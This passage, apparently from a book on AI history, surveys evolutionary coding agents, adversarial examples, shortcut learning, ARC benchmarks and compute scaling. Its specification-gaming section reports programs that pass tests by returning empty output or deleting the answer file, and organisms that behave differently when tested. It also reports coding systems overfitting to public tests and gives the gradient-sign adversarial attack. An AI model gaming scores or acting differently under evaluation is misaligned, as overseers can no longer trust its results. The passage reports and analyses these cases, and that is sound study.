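In NEAT and AmoebaNet, mutations are random, and most are useless or harmful. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves computer programs and uses a language model to write the mutations. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator, which is a program that scores other programs. The system uses a language model to modify programs from its database, runs the new versions through the evaluator, and adds the best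 working ones to the database. To keep the population varied, it can use separate subpopulations, called islands, or MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

One of AlphaEvolve's first tests was to find ways of multiplying tables of numbers with fewer multiplications. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that it matched the best known result for 38 of 54 table sizes and improved on it for 14. For two four-by-four tables of complex numbers, it found a method with 48 multiplications, where applying Volker Strassen's method twice takes 49. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for these methods by numerical optimisation, rather than the methods themselves, so evolution again designed the procedure but did not carry it out. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that this is an advantage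 because the language model, which needs a lot of computation, only has to design a search that can then run many times with little computation.

By 2026 there were several open-source versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve to search for tables of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. Other researchers have used such systems to speed up code for graphics processors and design scheduling rules.

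These systems still have a genetic algorithm's population, fitness scores, selection and inheritance, and some combine several parents, but their variation is no longer blind. A language model can read a program, identify why it might be slow and propose a fix, which is close to what Turing in 1950 expected a human experimenter to do. The model learned to do this by gradient descent on text and code that people had written.

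It is less clear how much the evolutionary part still contributes. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four such systems on 16 problems in mathematics and programming, with 100 rounds of changes per run. The line of descent from the starting program to the best one had a median of only six steps in mathematics and four in programming, so most changes did not lead to the best program.

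The most common changes adjusted numbers in an existing program, but changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run. Such repeats would be unsurprising in random mutation, but a programmer who remembered the earlier attempts would presumably make fewer of them.

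The evaluator can also mislead the search. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programming solutions on private tests that the systems had not seen. Two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's changes raised its contest rating by 1,606 points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lowered its rating by 1,610 despite a better public score. Pelleriti and colleagues also cite a finding by Gideoni and others that simple baselines can match elaborate evolutionary systems of this kind.

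## How flexible were the resulting systems?

AlphaZero's chess network beat the strongest chess programs but could not take a shogi board as input. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought that people misjudge such systems by reasoning from human players. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn that would help with many other things. A machine's skill may instead come from its designers' knowledge or from thousands of years of practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) wrote that experimenters with unlimited prior knowledge or training data can produce as much skill as they like. To measure flexibility, they have to test a system on something it has not practised.

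### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reports that a carefully calculated change, too slight for people to see, could make a network misclassify an image it had previously classified correctly. Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example. Other networks often misclassified the same altered image, including some that had a different number of layers or were trained on different images.

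Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the simplest part of a network, the weighted sum. Suppose a unit takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 dots, which is 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and its weights all have a size of 0.01. Now change every number by 1/255, the smallest step on the usual brightness scale. If each change has the same sign as its weight, they all push the total the same way:

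150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by only √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015. Random noise of the same strength is therefore nearly harmless. For a whole network, backpropagation can find the right signs. It calculates the slope of the error J with respect to each input x, instead of each weight, and the attacker moves every input a small distance ε uphill:

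altered input = x + ε × sign(∂J/∂x)

In the paper's best-known example, this changed a network's answer from "panda", with 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", with 99.3%.

Training networks on adversarial examples partly protects against them. On handwritten digits, it reduced one network's error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites evidence that some of the images that fool networks also fool people who see them only briefly.

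The problem has since become smaller, but it remains. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images to 74%, then a record, and estimated that people would reach about 90%. Theorists were still studying the cause in February 2026, when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* appeared.

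### Texture instead of shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied which features networks use to recognise images that, unlike adversarial examples, no attacker has designed to fool them. Many researchers believed that convolutional networks recognise a cat much as people do, by assembling edges into ears and legs and then into a whole shape.

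To test this, the researchers made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. They took the shapes and textures from pictures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. The table counts only the responses that matched the shape or the texture.

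| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50, a residual network | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The training task seems largely responsible for the networks' reliance on texture rather than shape. A network that processed images only in patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show most shapes, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images. Because textures worked so well, gradient descent put little pressure on networks to learn shapes.

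Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes but made the textures useless. The network limited to small patches scored only 10.0% on these images. ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time, although its design had not changed. It also coped better with most kinds of distortion, such as added noise, without having trained on them. A network trained on repainted images scored 82.6% on ordinary ones, while a network trained on ordinary images scored 16.4% on repainted ones.

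This is strong evidence that a network could score highly on ImageNet without recognising objects as people do. It is also evidence against a fixed limit in the method, since changing the data was enough to change what the network learned. Scale later had a similar effect. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported a network that chose the shape 87% of the time.

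### Known words in new combinations

A person who learns a new verb can immediately use it in phrases such as "do it twice". Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether recurrent networks could do the same. Their test, SCAN, pairs each of about 21,000 commands in a small artificial language with the sequence of actions it stands for. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "walk left" means LTURN WALK.

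When the researchers trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best got 99.8% of the rest right. They then changed how they divided the commands:

- They trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right.
- They trained on "jump" alone and on all the combinations of the other verbs, then tested combinations with "jump". The best network got 1.2% right.
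- They did the same with "turn left". The best network got 90.3% right.

The last two results differ because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had practised it in many contexts, but they had produced JUMP only by itself. The networks therefore reached 99.8% by filling gaps between familiar examples, not by learning a rule for "twice" that works with any verb.

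Language models have since done much better on SCAN. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prompted a version of GPT-3 to break each command into simpler ones and work through them in order. With 14 worked examples in its input and no further training, it got at least 99% right on every version of the test, including the one with longer commands. But the researchers had supplied the strategy, and the same model got 16% when it reasoned step by step without being told how to divide the commands.

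### Shortcuts in inference

BERT did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, which seems to require understanding both, but McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that it often used a shortcut. In the usual training data, the second sentence nearly always follows from the first when all its words appear there, so a network can score well by checking for shared words and ignoring their order.

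The HANS test consists of 30,000 sentence pairs in which shortcuts based on shared words work exactly half the time. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" but does not imply it. BERT had scored 84% on the standard test. On HANS it was nearly always right when the shortcut worked, but scored far below the 50% expected from guessing when the shortcut failed. Adding similar sentence pairs to the training data largely fixed the problem, so the network could represent the difference, but its original training data had rarely required it to.

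Standard test scores could not show which networks had the problem. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data, changing only the random elements of training. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On sentence pairs that swapped two nouns, like the doctor and the lawyer, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

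More pretraining reduced the reliance on shortcuts. Tu and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations Using Pre-trained Language Models* that better-pretrained networks learned more from the few training examples that contradicted a shortcut. The advantage disappeared when Tu and colleagues removed most of those examples.

### Altered games and unseen levels

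DQN's tunnel through the wall in Breakout looked like a plan, and a person who had thought of it could still use it if the paddle were slightly higher on the screen. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) trained A3C on a version of Breakout, then changed the game without retraining it. With the paddle slightly higher, A3C's average score was close to zero. The researchers' own system, which learned rules about how objects affect one another, averaged about 41, but it was given a list of the objects and their positions, while A3C had to find them in the image. The result is therefore better evidence of A3C's rigidity than of how well the other system would work from the screen image alone. The critic Gary Marcus cited A3C's rigidity in his case against deep learning.

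Agents trained on individual Atari games still adapt poorly when those games change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), by Delfosse and colleagues, tested agents on simplified versions of the games they had learned. People have no trouble with such changes, but the agents' scores fell sharply.

One likely cause is that an Atari game is nearly the same every time, so an agent never needs to learn anything more general. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) built CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, and a program generates the levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on new levels than on old ones, and a gap remained even with 16,000.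 Dropout and random changes to the images, both used earlier in AlexNet, narrowed the gap.

Even an agent that handles new levels may have learned the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the far right during training. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved it elsewhere after training, and the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The agent could still jump over obstacles, but its training had not distinguished getting the coin from going right, because both earned the same rewards.

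Training on a much wider variety of tasks has produced more flexible agents. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind, 2023) describes an agent that learned unfamiliar tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world about as quickly as people did. Its weights stayed fixed while it learned, as in the two-loop arrangement Clune had proposed, but it first needed an enormous amount of training on other tasks in the same world.

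### Montezuma's Revenge and Go-Explore

Montezuma's Revenge requires a different kind of flexibility, because the player must work out what to do before getting any reward. To earn the first points, the character must climb down ladders, jump to a rope, avoid a rolling skull and reach a key. Random button presses almost never complete this sequence. DQN scored zero, while the professional tester scored 4,367.

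Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, argued that exploring agents tend to lose track of promising places they have already reached. Their method works as follows:

1. Shrink each screen image to a grid of 11 by 8 dots with eight shades of grey, and treat images that look the same at this size as the same place.
2. Keep an archive of every place reached and the best way of getting there.
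3. Pick a place from the archive, return to it directly by restoring a saved state of the game, and press buttons at random from there.
4. Add any new places to the archive and repeat.
5. Once the archive contains a high-scoring series of moves, train a network to reproduce it when the game's timing varies slightly.

The trained networks averaged over 43,000 points, about four times the previous record. When the researchers also provided the method with information such as the character's position and room number, the average rose above 650,000. The best run reached nearly 18 million, compared with the human world record of 1.2 million.

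Like novelty search, Go-Explore shows that a search can do better by collecting new situations than by trying to raise its score. It was weaker evidence about flexible agents because it relied on restoring saved game states, which is impossible in the physical world. A later version avoided this by learning to return to each place through ordinary play. By then, Agent57 had also beaten the human benchmark on this game.

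### Evolution and the wrong target

Evolutionary searches have often found solutions that nobody wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from researchers who saw this happen.

In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve ways to walk. Some instead evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, which scored well because falling from a great height is fast and the test ended before the creature had to go any further.

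GenProg, a system that repairs computer programs by evolution, was used on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked that the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because nothing in it was out of order. In another task, the fitness function compared a program's output with the right answer in a stored file. One evolved program deleted the file and returned nothing, which then counted as a match.

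Charles Ofria studied populations of small self-copying programs and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test environment's particular inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

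Neither foresight nor an intention to cheat is necessary for any of this. A search can only use the score, and wherever the score and the purpose differ, it has no reason to prefer the purpose. How often this causes trouble depends on the strength of the search. Suppose that one candidate in a million exploits a flaw in the test and so scores higher than any honest candidate. The chance of finding at least one such candidate in n random tries is:

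1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If each random candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting a flaw in the scoring, the chance that at least one does so in a thousand tries is 0.1%, and the flaw will probably go unnoticed. In ten million tries the chance is 99.995%, and the winner will almost certainly be a candidate that exploits the flaw. Evolution and gradient descent can find such a candidate much sooner than random search, because they build on partial successes. For example, if creatures are scored on speed, a slightly taller one can score slightly higher by falling slightly faster.

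The argument applies to any powerful optimiser. An adversarial attack searches for an image that raises the score of a wrong label, and it finds one that looks nothing like that label. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent went round in circles hitting the same few targets, never finished the race, and scored about 20% more than human players. More capable systems have had the same problem, including the evolutionary coding systems of 2026 that overfitted to their public tests. Experimenters can fix each flaw once they know about it, but a stronger search may then find another.

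### Chollet's definition of intelligence

If skill can be bought, a measure of intelligence has to take account of the price. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weightings, his formula has this form:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalisation) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation is difficult when the task differs greatly from anything in the system's experience. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, and both started with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If one needed 10 units of experience and the other 1,000, their totals of knowledge and experience are 20 and 1,010. The measure divides by these totals, so it rates the first system about 50 times as intelligent on that task. AlphaZero's 44 million games therefore lower its score.

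Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, and no general procedure can find that length. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions the definition of intelligence as efficient learning. It accepts that such learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

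Chollet also made a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count. Every puzzle has a different rule, so practising on old puzzles should help only a little.

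A simple puzzle of this kind might use grids with three rows of five squares:

- In the first example, the top row has a red square at the left end and a grey square in fourth place. In the answer, the first three squares are red and the grey one is still there.
- In the second example, the bottom row has a blue square at the left end and nothing else. In the answer, the whole row is blue.
- The test grid has a green square at the left end of the middle row and a grey square in third place.

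The solver has to find the rule from two examples. "Extend the colour to the right until something blocks it" fits both, so the answer has two green squares followed by the grey one. "Fill the row" fits only the second example, and "paint three squares" fits only the first.

### ARC since 2019

The best entry in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. It searched through combinations of hand-written operations and used no neural network. Neural networks overtook this approach within a few years, and the organisers have twice responded with a harder version.

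| Version | Test | Early result | Newest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | About 20%, best entry in 2020 | 97.5%, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles | 24.03%, best entry in 2025 | 91.25%, Fields Model, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions | Below 1%, all leading models | 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup; 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with extra software |

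The December results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used an evolutionary search for short programs, without a neural network, and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each. A combination of this search and the neural system that won in 2025 scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, higher than the neural system's winning score.

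ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to Chollet's definition because it scores how much a player has to try before succeeding. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal of each game. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is:

(human actions / AI actions)²

The score cannot exceed 100%. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores only 1%. At launch, the human figure was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players.

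Six months later, models had surpassed the human standard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the software around it. The model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and up to 99.9% when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between moves. The higher score is reasonable evidence of what the model could do, because that software was not designed for particular games. By contrast, an earlier hand-made program brought Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game the program's designers knew but left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one.

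It is less certain how far these abilities extend beyond ARC. The format was public before the later models finished training, so developers could have trained them on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly objects that the whole ARC series may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

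Counting actions also leaves out what a model learned before the game began, which Chollet's formula includes. GPT-6 Astra needed little experience of each game, but it had been trained on far more text than any person could read. ARC Prize did not consider the model's result proof of general intelligence, because the games are small, have fixed goals and always respond the same way. The organisers plan a fourth version for early 2027 that will test whether models can come up with new ideas.

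### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

By late 2026, leading models could handle many tasks they had not practised, and researchers had begun to ask how reliably they did so. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

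The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family of questions, they averaged 85.8%. Part of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions right only 89% of the time. The researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in testing, so the results overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general. For someone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised, the lower figure is more relevant.

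Images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Harder visual tests can produce a far larger gap. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), three people averaged 96.1% on tasks such as counting tangled loops. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, despite being among the strongest models at reasoning and programming. Newer models have since replaced both.

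## How much of the progress came from more computing?

The models that passed the human standard on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 took far more computation to train than AlexNet did in 2012, but they also relied on network designs and training methods that nobody had then. *AI and compute* (2018), OpenAI's analysis of the largest training runs since AlexNet, is the best-known case for the importance of hardware.

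### A 300,000-fold increase

OpenAI's researchers chose results that were well known, had used a lot of computing for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. Where they could, they counted the arithmetic. AlexNet needs roughly 0.7 billion multiplications to process an image, each followed by an addition. That makes two operations apiece, and the backward pass makes training on an image three times as costly as classifying it. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes through them, the total is:

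0.7 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.5 × 10^17 operations

For some results, "AI and Compute" (2018) estimated the computation used by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time, assuming that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. On these estimates, AlphaGo Zero used more than 300,000 times as much computation in 2017 as AlexNet had five years earlier. The computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. At the usual pace of progress in chips, doubling every two years, it would have increased only sevenfold. Most of the growth therefore came from paying for more chips, or for chips specialised for neural networks.

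Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, objected that experiments growing at this rate would soon be unaffordable, and estimated that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. If a training run costs $10 million and the price of computing halves every two years, a developer who keeps doubling the computation every 3.4 months would have to spend about eight times as much each year, reaching $5 billion after three years and $360 billion after five.

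The growth slowed well before that. GPT-3, which used the most computation of any model in 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. If the 2018 trend had continued, it would have used about 550 times as much. From 2010 to 2022, the doubling time was closer to six months. That is still much faster than chips improved, but the growth OpenAI had measured was exceptional, partly because AlphaGo Zero used so much more computation than other systems of its time.

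### When extra machines stop helping

Using more chips at once helps only up to a limit. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI worked out where that limit lies for gradient descent. Each step averages the slopes from a batch of examples. Adding examples to a small batch makes the step much better because the average is noisy, but the average in a very large batch is already close to the true slope, so more examples hardly change it.

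The critical batch size, C, marks the change from one situation to the other. If training would take S steps with the exact slope, then with batches of B examples it takes about:

steps = S × (1 + C/B)

Multiplying the steps by B gives the number of examples processed, which determines the total computation. Suppose S is 10,000, C is 1,000, and each machine can handle 100 examples at a time:

| Machines | Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
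|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,100 | 1,010 million |

The first tenfold increase in machines makes training 5.5 times faster, but the last tenfold increase cuts training time by 8% and multiplies the arithmetic by nine.

McCandlish and colleagues found that they could roughly predict the largest useful batch size from how much the gradients for single examples differ. This limit ranged from tens of thousands of images for ImageNet to millions of game positions for Dota 2. It also rises during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the network improves while the differences between examples remain. Difficult tasks can therefore use more machines at once than easy ones, which helps explain why the largest runs of the period were in games.

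Developers can also use extra machines for work that doesn't enlarge the batch, such as searching over network designs or self-play of the kind AlphaZero used. iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* reports that OpenAI credited both methods, along with huge batches and specialised chips, with raising the limits on parallelism.

### Scaling laws

How much all this computation is worth depends on how quickly errors fall as training grows. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured this at the Chinese company Baidu. They trained networks on larger and larger portions of a dataset, looked for the best network size for each portion, and recorded the error on examples they had held back. The errors followed a power law:

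error = α × m^(−β) + γ

Here m is the number of training examples, and γ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The exponent β sets how fast the rest of the error falls as m grows, and α sets its level. When γ is small enough to ignore, multiplying the data by a fixed number always divides the error by a fixed number.

For classifying images, β was 0.309. To halve the error, the data must grow by a factor k for which k^(−0.309) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.309), or about 9.4. Someone with a million labelled images would need 9.4 million to halve the error and about 89 million to halve it again. Other tasks were far more demanding:

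| Task | Exponent β | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (first guess) | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translating | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 36,000 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations far beyond any dataset in the study, and in practice γ would keep the error from falling that far, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The law also fails for very small datasets, where a network does little better than guessing and a few more examples make hardly any difference.

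Better network designs lowered the error but did not seem to change the exponent. If so, a better design has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor, whatever the scale. The factor is larger where the curve is flatter, that is, on tasks where extra data helps less. By the formula, a design that cuts the error by a fifth has the same effect as using about twice as much data in image classification and about 29 times as much in predicting words.

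*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) argued that earlier studies had shown that a power law existed but gave no way to predict how a particular network would perform. It related error to both network size and the amount of data, so that small experiments could forecast the results of larger ones.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues in 2020, measured how the error of transformers fell as computation grew. Over more than seven orders of magnitude, the error followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the computation cut it by about 11%. The paper advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger networks. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the network and its training text should instead grow in roughly equal proportion. Their model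 Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion words and pieces of words. It beat Gopher, which used a similar amount of computation but had four times as many weights and about a fifth as much training text. The improvement came from dividing the computation better between network size and training text, without faster chips or a new kind of network.

### What a lower error leaves out

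A scaling law forecasts how well a model will predict text, but not what the model will be able to do. The difference was already visible in GPT-2, where perplexity fell steadily across the four model sizes while some abilities barely appeared until the largest.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published in November 2026, gives a longer record. It reports log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason step by step. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity, the effective number of equally likely choices at each point, fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki wrote that it had not been at all clear beforehand which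 abilities would appear at which level.

Abilities can also improve when the prediction error doesn't. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that pretraining loss ignores the reinforcement learning that developers apply afterwards. By then he was chief science officer of Anthropic, which had its own version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

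| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They beat GPT-4.5, although it was better at predicting text. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet show a similar pattern: all three had a loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. These results show that a scaling law for pretraining covers only one of the ways to use computing. They don't show that computing was unimportant, because reinforcement learning and long answers use it too.

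### Getting more from the same computation

Researchers can isolate the gains from better algorithms by measuring how much computation it takes to reach a fixed result. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020) applied this method to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to reach it, a halving about every 16 months. The computation needed fell faster in translation and Go. A transformer outperformed a three-year-old translation system with 61 times less training computation, and AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero a year later with an eighth of the computation.

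The two OpenAI studies allow a rough split of the 2010s' progress between computing and algorithms. The computing used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 44. In powers of ten, that is about 5.5 from computing and 1.6 from algorithms, so computing accounts for about three quarters of the total. But the first figure compares an image classifier with a Go program, and the second covers only image classification over a slightly longer period. The method also measures algorithmic progress only by the reduction in computing needed for old results. It leaves out results that the older method could not have reached with any amount of computing. For example, more computing would not have made a plain 34-layer network match a residual one.

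Algorithms play a larger role in later estimates for language models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues placed models and tests on a common scale, which let them compare how much computation older and newer models needed for the same ability. They estimated that efficiency rose about sixfold a year. The ImageNet figure works out to about 1.7-fold a year.

A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives a similar rate. According to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, contestants cut the time to reach a fixed error from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, about 6.5-fold a year. Some of the speedup comes from software that makes the chips run more efficiently, and contestants could tune everything to one small task. The agreement between the two rates may be partly luck.

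In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If the trend in "AI and compute" had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest training runs of late 2026 would have used about 10^33 operations.

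This is strong evidence that the size of the final training run has become a poor guide to what a model can do, but weaker evidence that computing matters less overall, because the total for one run omits earlier experiments. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### The sudden fall in 2026

The losses of OpenAI's models have also fallen faster recently than steady growth in computing would predict. Ajeya Cotra, whose evolution anchor came up earlier, now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Under a power law, each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple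 of computation than the last, so steady growth in computing should have produced a slowdown.

OpenAI attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and to a smaller extent to AI doing some of the research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more mundane version of this, in which OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing it had not been able to exploit. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, partly in computing and partly in algorithms.

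The slow period fits that explanation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi noted that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. The post also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Zvi doubts this, but OpenAI used only a small sample of code.

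The models were not improving seven times as fast in general. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the factor ranges from four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, and that two indexes of overall capability show no such break. Researchers at METR suggested that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that progress on this skill could raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss, as happened with o1. Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026, but the change was smaller.

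### Why the two causes are hard to separate

The experiments that produce better algorithms require computing. Google's researchers trained thousands of networks to find AmoebaNet's building blocks, so counting only the computing used by the final network would attribute all of the improvement to the algorithm. According to OpenAI, AI models were helping to design their successors by 2026, and those models also need computing.

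Some discoveries need little computing. The NanoGPT contest produced a new optimiser called Muon, tested on a network with 124 million weights, and the developers of the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later adopted it. But a small experiment can't show whether an idea will help more or less in a much larger network.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate the difficulty. In a "mixture of experts", only part of the network works on any given word. Such a design might save 10% of the computation in a small training run and 75% in a run 100,000 times larger. Someone who measures the saving at the larger size credits the algorithm with a fourfold gain, although most of that gain depends on the extra computing.

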